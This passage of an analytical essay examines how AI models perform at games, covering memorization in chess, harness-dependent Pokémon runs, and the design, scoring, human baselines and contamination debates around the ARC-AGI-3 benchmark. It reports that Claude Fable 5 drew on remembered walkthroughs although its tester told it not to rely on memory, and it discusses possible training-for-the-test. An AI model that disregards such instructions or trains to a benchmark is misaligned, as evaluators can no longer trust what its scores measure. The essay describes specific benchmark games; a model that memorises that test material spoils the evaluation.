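The test did not include people, who would probably also play worse from random positions. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose nearly all of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. So human experts also depend on familiar patterns, though they still follow the rules when a position is unfamiliar.

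Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's play. In random positions, it lost an average of 8.5 pawns with minimal reasoning and 3.0 with moderate reasoning. In familiar positions, its loss fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each additional thousand tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions. This conclusion seems too strong, because the overall improvement was 77% in familiar positions, 85% in scrambled ones and 65% in random ones. If reasoning mostly helped a model to retrieve known positions, it should not have helped most in scrambled positions, which were not in the database. GPT-5 wrote about five times as much for a random position as for a familiar one, so it could partly make up for missing knowledge, but only with much more computation.

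*Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and Cao, 2025) proposes a test that would avoid the difference in difficulty. The test checks whether a model still judges a position the same way after changes that should not affect its evaluation.

### Pokémon with less and less help

In the Pokémon games, a player explores a region, trains a team of creatures and beats eight gym leaders before a final series of battles. Finishing a game takes a person about 25 hours. Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red in early 2025, and other developers' models soon followed. The runs are hard to compare because each model played through a different harness.

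Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym in Pokémon Red. Its harness supplied screenshots, information from the game's memory, such as the player's coordinates, and a tool for walking to a chosen place. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, the harness also kept a knowledge base for the model and summarized the conversation when it grew too long. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue with a harness that gave it more assistance, including separate helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles.

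OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red later that year. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* reports that o3 took 18,184 steps and GPT-5 took 6,470. According to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, o3 needed more than 15 days and GPT-5 about seven. Both models were much slower than a person.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that Claude did not finish Pokémon Red until May 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps in a single office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion full of switches. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in only 30,000 steps but stayed there for months because it did not recognize the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game. Its harness had new tools for enlarging parts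 of the screen and storing screenshots, and it could enter more button presses in one step, so its step counts are not directly comparable with those of earlier versions.

The post therefore attributes the win to better vision, which happened to remove the last obstacle, rather than to a breakthrough in intelligence. This also makes the earlier failures poor evidence of weak learning, although some were plainly failures of reasoning. For example, a person looking for somewhere to push a boulder would have tried the one floor tile that looked different.

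In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. The following month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed from images alone. Neither company gives a time or a number of actions, but both models worked from images and their own notes to do what had recently required a good deal of engineering.

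VideoGameBench, a broader test from 2025, gives models raw screenshots of commercial games and does not pause the games while the models think. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* gives the best model's score as 0.48%, where finishing every game would be 100%. No model got further than 0.9% in Pokémon Crystal. These figures predate both FireRed wins and are probably far too low for the models of late 2026.

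### The same model without a walkthrough

Anthropic did not publish its harness, so Hu built one. On each turn, Fable 5 received a screenshot and its own notes, and could press a few buttons. The harness regularly replaced the history with a summary that the model wrote. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and reached the next route within 2,000 turns. Hu estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns.

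Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel in the next town and deliver it to a professor. The parcel did not come up in the game until 141 turns later. On a later route, the model recognized a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. Hu had instructed the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

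Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* describes a second run with the same model and harness on a game for which the model had no guide. The game, a fan-made version of FireRed released in January 2026, has the same menus and style of battle but a new story in which the player joins the original's villains.

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
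| Time taken | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far, although it wrote nearly twice as much per turn. It still learned a good deal. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water, and it planned a rematch against an opponent who had beaten it, and won. It struggled most with navigation. It walked past a building where creatures can recover, and when a quest sent it there five hours later, it did not know where the building was.

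These runs suggest that memorized guides made Fable 5 roughly three times as fast, and that it could make slow progress without them. But each game had only one run, and Hu notes that the fan-made game starts in a much more confusing maze than FireRed. Hu's other runs fit this explanation only loosely. In Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the model also remembered the game's walkthrough, and it played faster than in FireRed. But in Pokémon Crystal, it failed three times to cross the first route. Crystal is also old and popular, with many guides, so either the model remembered them poorly, as Hu believes, or the route's layout was hard for it to read.

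Hu plans to rearrange the map of Pokémon FireRed, leaving everything else unchanged, to test whether a model is relying on the walkthrough or reading the screen. A model that relied on the walkthrough would go to the wrong places, while one that read the screen would do about as well as before.

### A game newer than the training data

Slay the Spire 2 is closer to a clean test because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. The player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and choosing new cards along the way. Each attempt has different enemies and rewards. OpenAI reports that the model completed one of the game's randomized daily challenges by operating a computer. Ethan Mollick, a professor, had posted a recording of the run.

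The training text cannot have included a guide to the finished game, and even a complete guide could not have listed the right moves for a random challenge. The model must therefore have worked out many of its choices during play, which is better evidence of transfer than any of the Pokémon wins.

The win does not show learning from nothing, however, because the game is a sequel. People have written a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, which GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten. Many of the principles carry over, such as keeping a deck small, and the effects are written on the cards. For a model that can already play the first game, the second is more like a rule variant than a new game. OpenAI also doesn't report how many attempts the model made or how long it took, so the win could be typical or lucky. A fair comparison would count how many attempts the model and experienced players of the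 first game each needed before they won regularly.

Researchers can further limit the role of recall by inventing games for a test. Language models came close to human players in *Learn2Play Bench* and in the games Botos and colleagues used, and recall alone would not explain these results. Evidence from chess and Pokémon shows that familiar material still makes a large difference, especially when a model has little time to reason or has to find its way around a map.

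### Whether developers now train models on games

All of this assumes that developers did not train their models to play these particular games, which is already doubtful for chess. OpenAI selected the chess games in GPT-4's training text by the strength of the players, although the model was still only learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning on a game would depart further from the assumption, because the model would then practise the game much as AlphaZero did.

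Researchers have trained language models to play games. After the launch of Fable 5, Karten (2026) wrote that training models to play games from images was "not just limited to Anthropic" and that Karten's group had already done it with a small open model. Karten called Fable 5's result a scaled-up version of that work. This implies that Anthropic trains its models on games, but Karten offers no evidence. Under the post about Claude's win at Pokémon Red, one reader wondered whether Opus 4.7 had received special training. Another replied that Anthropic would have done that much earlier if it were going to, and that the improvement looked gradual.

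Hu thinks special training is also possible, since Anthropic uses Pokémon as a public showcase, but notes that the internet has so many guides to FireRed that a model could have memorized the game without special training. Hu suggests giving several companies' models the same quiz about obscure details of FireRed. If they all did well, their knowledge more likely came from public text.

The results would still have value if the model had trained on games. If practice at Pokémon made it better at games outside its training, it would have gained a general ability. But a win at Pokémon would then show the same thing as AlphaZero's wins, that a training method can produce skill at a game its developers chose. Fable 5's slow progress in the fan-made game suggests that any such practice had done little to help it navigate an unfamiliar map.

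## ARC-AGI-3, a test with unfamiliar games

An unpublished game avoids most of these doubts, because no model can have read a guide to it or practised it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 handmade games. It scores players by how few actions they need compared with people playing for the first time. The leading language models scored below 1% at its release, and a newer one scored nearly 100% in September.

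### Games without instructions

In every game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions are no advantage. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The only sign of success is that a level ends and the next one begins.

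The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make the games new to everyone. The games draw only on core knowledge, as Chollet's first ARC puzzles did, and avoid numbers, letters, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements.

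The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They rejected a pair if a single program could solve both games and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test is lenient because a program that solves both games must be at least as long as the shortest solution to either one. If all the programs are as short as possible, only near-duplicates can fail.

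### Playing LS20 for the first time

In LS20, one of the public games, the player has only the four arrow keys. Pressing them shows which object is the player's piece and where it can go. A bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. While exploring the map, the player touches an object that changes the shape of a symbol. The exit opens only when this symbol has the right shape, so the player has to discover both what the object does and why to use it.

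*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the game then becomes harder. The second level adds items that refill the supply of steps, and in the third the symbol must also have the right colour. By the fifth level, according to *Schema* (2026), the object that rotates the symbol moves around, so the player has to plan both when and where to meet it.

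A player who fails can restart the level but cannot return to finished levels or restart the whole game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that restarting counts as an action for an AI system.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and collected 144 successful attempts by 64 people. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it did not work. Another noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy stayed. Half the recordings contained rough descriptions like this, which were often precise enough to act on.

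### How secrecy is meant to prevent preparation

The two earlier ARC benchmarks also had secret test puzzles, but these resembled the published ones, so a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model used ARC's colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show that anyone trained it on millions of imitations.

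ARC-AGI-3 therefore has far more secret games than public ones, and the secret games are harder and work differently:

- The 25 public games demonstrate the format, and anyone can play them.
- The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak.
- The 55 fully private games are for a prize competition, and only a few partners have access to them.

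The foundation does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. It released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions, to show how little such scores can mean. The foundation's official results also exclude systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

Developers can still train a model on games of the same general kind, and the foundation can't inspect how they trained a commercial model. The foundation has to rely on the secret games being different enough that such training helps little.

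### What the 2025 preview taught about random search

In July 2025 the foundation released three preview games and held a contest on three secret ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) concluded that some of these games were too easy for random search. The winning program learned which actions change the picture and concentrated on those. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions.

Rudakov and colleagues used a program that did no learning. It kept a map of every screen it had seen and went to the nearest untried action, starting with things that looked like buttons. In eight-hour runs, it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, random play completed six levels of the secret games, one more than the best contest entry based on a language model.

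LS20 was harder to search. Rudakov and colleagues' program typically needed 124 actions for the first level and about 3,200 for the second, and it never solved the third.

Entries rank differently when actions are counted as well as levels. In the contest, Rudakov's entry completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. An entry that used a language model completed only 5 levels, but in 11,890 actions, and scored 8.04%.

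For the full benchmark, the designers also used automatic checks to require that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts and never get past a later level in a million actions. They were less strict about first levels, and random play wins the first level of LS20 once in 355 attempts.

### The scoring formula

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the agent's number of actions on each level, a, with a human baseline, h:

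> level score = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25 on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. A level that the agent does not finish scores 0. The maximum is 1.15, according to both the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, but the paper's formula also squares this maximum, which would allow 1.32.

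The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with six levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.31 |
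| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.77 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 32% for the game, although it finished five of the six levels. Without the squaring it would have scored 43%.

The game score also cannot exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight, here 15/21, or 71%. This limit prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The benchmark score is the plain average of all the game scores.

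momom2, a forum user who reviewed the paper, objects that the formula punishes agents below the human level for no good reason, so the score is informative mainly near that level. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as people. Either choice is defensible, but a single number hides a good deal. An agent that finishes all six levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 29%. The first has clearly understood more of the game, so reports should also give the number of levels completed.

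To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that uses five times the baseline on any level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4%, but the agent also loses the chance to play later levels, which carry more weight and which it might have played well.

### Which human baseline applies

The baseline changed soon after the launch. In March it was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and no level's score could exceed 1. The foundation then noticed that in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient player partly measured luck.

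ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would be the median player instead, and that the maximum level score would rise to 1.15 so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. The paper's version of 20 April already includes both changes. So ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, correctly describes the baseline as the median of the players who completed the level. If the number of players is even, the slower of the two middle players sets the baseline.

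The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. It made no difference on some of the hardest levels, which only two or three people finished, because the median of so few players under this rule is also the second-best. Five of the 25 public games end with such a level.

The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so on difficult levels the baseline comes from a very small group of more successful players.

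### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special skill. According to the paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's post about the study gives 458 participants.) Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody told them that the games were for testing AI. They had one attempt at each game, lasting at most 30 minutes.

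A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had finished all its levels, usually out of about ten. This is what the launch announcement meant by "Humans score 100%". It does not mean that the average person finishes every game, or that any one person could finish all 135, since participants tried only about nine each. Success also varied greatly between the public games:

| Game | People who tried it | Finished every level |
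|---|---|---|
| R11L | 10 | 10 |
| TU93 | 13 | 9 |
| LS20 | 13 | 6 |
| FT09 | 10 | 4 |
| KA59 | 10 | 3 |
| SP80 | 12 | 2 |
| BP35 | 14 | 2 |

Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Some people got stuck at the start, and three of the ten who tried KA59 did not finish its first level. Others came close to finishing. In BP35, nine of the 14 players completed at least seven of the nine levels.

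The launch announcement's comparison of 100% for humans with 0.26% for AI was misleading, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an RHAE score. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester's RHAE score on the public games would be 48%. momom2's rougher estimate is 40% to 80%. People would probably score lower on the secret games, which are harder, but even a score well below 48% would have been far ahead of any AI system at the time.

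The human figures may also understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players probably gave up early. Players were paid $5 for each finished game, which gave them a reason to move on from a hard one. However, the foundation excluded sessions in which people made little effort and counted an attempt only after more than 30 actions.

A score of 100% is a much higher standard than average human performance, because it requires a system to finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical person who completed that level.

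### What the action count leaves out

The foundation wants the number of actions to reflect several things, including the data, time and computing power a player uses and the risk it takes. The number works fairly well for data and risk, because each action gives the player new information and may cause a loss. But it barely reflects computing power, because an agent can reason for an hour or simulate a thousand moves before it acts, and only the action counts toward the score.

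Like Chollet's formula, the ARC-AGI-3 score ignores computation, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports the cost of each run separately. Human participants' basic fees came to about $13 per attempted game, while testing one advanced model on the full evaluation set can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Leaving out computation also affects the comparison with people. The participants' pay depended on finishing games, and a session lasted 90 minutes, so they had a reason to play quickly and little reason to save actions. Trying something is often faster than thinking it through. A system that uses more computation before each action could therefore beat the human baseline without being better at learning.

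The score counts actions that explore a game the same as actions that carry out a plan, so a cautious player who tests every object gets a lower score than one who guesses correctly. The penalty is reduced because the human baseline also includes exploration. The first level also has little weight. In a game with six levels, an agent that takes four times as many actions as the baseline on the first level loses less than 5% of the game score. Later levels introduce new elements, and exploring those thoroughly lowers the score more.

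The assumption that the games require only core knowledge is harder to defend. LS20 has a shrinking supply of steps, items that refill it and three lives, which are all conventions of video games. In a quarter of the successful attempts that Liu and colleagues recorded, players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. AI agents did so about as often. One agent compared the public game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another recognized the puzzle Lights Out in FT09. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes FT09 as a game in which patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a colour.

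These similarities make it harder to tell how much of a good score comes from learning quickly. A language model has read about far more games than any of the participants has played, and RHAE does not deduct for prior knowledge, whereas Chollet's formula would. The test still has some value, since a player who knew Lights Out would still have to work out what the patterns in FT09 mean.

People and models also receive the games in different forms. People saw a coloured picture, while OpenAI notes that its model received each screen as text, although ARC Prize says that both had identical information. People recognize shapes easily, but a model may have to work them out from rows of symbols. This probably gives people an advantage. Models benefit from training on a wide range of writing about games, and the score doesn't show which advantage matters more.

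## How AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100%

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, but their harnesses also gave them better memory, and developers may have trained them on similar games. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same games and the same harness. In the table, the semi-private games are secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own, and the Provider Adapter adds memory features made by the model's developer.

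| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with memory features | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
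| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |

### How the early models failed

Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking when ARC-AGI-3 launched (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18% on the semi-private games in the standard harness.

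For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. They wrote down the right strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Normal runs did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so they used extra runs that asked it to explain its reasoning.

Models most often failed because they noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In CD82, the player has to copy a target picture by turning a container of paint and then pouring. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

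The models also confused the games with ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, the game in which a symbol has to match an exit, as a form of Breakout. The two models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. Prior knowledge similarly misled the people who ran straight to the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game.

Models sometimes finished a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of KA59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

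ARC Prize thinks Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including right ones, but did not commit to any. In the game AR25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered the Tower of Hanoi.

Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the test cost over $10,000, the foundation's limit for a test. ARC Prize also reworded its standard prompt to invite models to pass useful context forward with each action, so the standard harness changed slightly during the year.

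### The record rises twice in July

On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the standard harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this scandalous for a model that did so well at mathematics and programming.

Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had finished before. It played four of them at or above the human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It translated games into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do. ARC Prize attributed the higher score to stronger logical reasoning.

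### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI did not understand why Sol was so bad at simple puzzle games, and found that the harness was much of the reason. Sol reasons in hidden text before it acts. ARC Prize's harness discarded this text after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, and each takes at least one character, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. After a hundred actions, Sol had lost access to more than half of what it had tried.

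OpenAI changed both. With retained reasoning, the hidden text stays in the conversation from one action to the next. With compaction, the software replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote only a sixth as much because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

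The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was on the public games and Opus 5's was on the harder semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If the same ratio held with the memory features, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

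OpenAI's experiment still matters for interpreting the earlier results. Some of what had looked like an inability to learn was an inability to remember, which the testers had unintentionally imposed on the AI models but not on the human players.

### Which harnesses count

Chollet replied to OpenAI by proposing a rule against harnesses that are built for ARC-AGI-3 or contain knowledge of its format. Developers could still use general settings that any customer can turn on, as long as they report the settings and the cost. The rule would allow Sol's memory features.

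Harnesses that break the rule had already produced much higher scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against the recorded moves, and use it to plan. They scored 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game's score was below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result, whereas human testers had only one attempt.

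In August NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system, AVO, had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% is Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize does not list the 100% among its results, so the two figures may not be comparable.

These projects did not retrain the models, so Opus 4.8 could do far more than its official 1.5% suggested, with software to guide how it organized its investigation. But the engineers supplied part of the method of learning when they wrote that software, which they could tune on the public games. Such gains can also be narrow. In ARC Prize's launch paper, a specialized harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the model scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness.

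Since September, ARC Prize has reported two official scores, one from its standard harness and one from the Provider Adapter. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. Neither gives the model advice about the games.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

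OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that it "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
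| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did the same, and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, because both scores come from the standard harness.

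TNW also points to the last row, where Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard harness. If the "none" setting switches hidden reasoning off completely, there was no reasoning to retain, and most of the benefit must have come from compaction.

But better memory alone cannot explain the rise from Sol to Astra. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games without the memory features, while Sol scored only 38.3% with them on the easier public games. So the model itself had improved a great deal in the two months between Sol and Astra, and the memory features then raised Astra's score to nearly 100%.

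ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. That is reasonable, but the standard harness tests note-taking under conditions that no human player faced. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, and the standard harness for comparing models with one another.

The choice of harness also affects which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's December results that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms GPT-6.2's 100% and lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. It does not give the standard scores or name the harness, but these higher scores evidently come from the Provider Adapter. The three models' scores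 differ by less than three points with that harness, compared with more than 30 in the standard one.

### How Astra played

Astra made up a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes. In S5I5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number after each verb is a colour, and the number after "to" is the target length. Other notes recorded the current level, the rotation of a part, or which spot to click to shorten a mechanism. In WA30, Astra wrote down the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player faced and whether it was carrying anything.

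ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like these, but Astra's were denser and more precise. Its shorthand connected the objects, the rules and the actions to take next, which suggests that Astra had overcome the weakness ARC Prize found in Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Those models could describe the effect of a key but did not fit it into a plan.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built small programs for each game. In TU93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues built a similar method into their harness. ARC Prize does not compare these runs with human play because people had no such tools.

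### An expectation that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that a model might eventually finish the games but would probably still need many more actions than people to explore them. In the Provider Adapter, with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

ARC Prize concluded that its expectation still holds for programs that search by brute force, but not for the leading models. These tend to either get stuck because they have not understood a game, or understand it and usually play about as efficiently as a person. The results for Opus 5 already fit this pattern, since it matched or beat people on four of the five games it was first to finish.

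This result challenges the view that machines win only through massive practice. As far as anyone knows, Astra did not practise these games beforehand, and it attempted about half as many actions as the typical successful person. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because the score doesn't count computation and the people had little reason to save actions. But even if they had played rather more carefully, Astra would still have matched the baseline on most levels.

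An all-or-nothing pattern does not show whether a model worked out a new rule from a few observations or recognized one from its training, because the model would play efficiently from then on in either case.

### What the games cost

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt, plus the $5 bonus for finishing.

People finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each finished game cost roughly $35. By this estimate, Astra cost about ten times as much as a person. Comparing Astra's cost with the basic fee alone gives 26 times. The semi-private games are harder, so the human cost per finished game would be higher still.

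ARC Prize notes that most of the fee compensated people for their time and willingness to take part. It also estimates that a brain would use 0.067 cents of electricity per attempted game. By that measure, Astra costs about 500,000 times as much, but this comparison is no fairer, because Astra's price covers the company's computers, staff and profit as well as electricity.

With the Provider Adapter, runs at maximum reasoning cost about a quarter less than runs with no reasoning, probably because a model that thinks longer needs fewer actions, and each action requires another request. The memory features also saved money. When both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

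Scores also rose much faster than costs. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at a cost of over $10,000. A few months later, an AI system completed almost every level of the same games for less than twice as much.

### Whether developers trained for the test

Developers had been able to study the format since March, and the launch preview had shown some of it in 2025. They could have invented thousands of similar games and trained their models on them.

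ARC Prize suspected this before ARC-AGI-3 came out. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that models reason well only in areas their training has covered, and that this makes new forms of contamination possible.

The most specific evidence concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic built after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the jump in its score. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where it scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is what one would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games of the same kind, though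 the Witness results cannot show what was in the training data.

Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that the puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a bad result on one game may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

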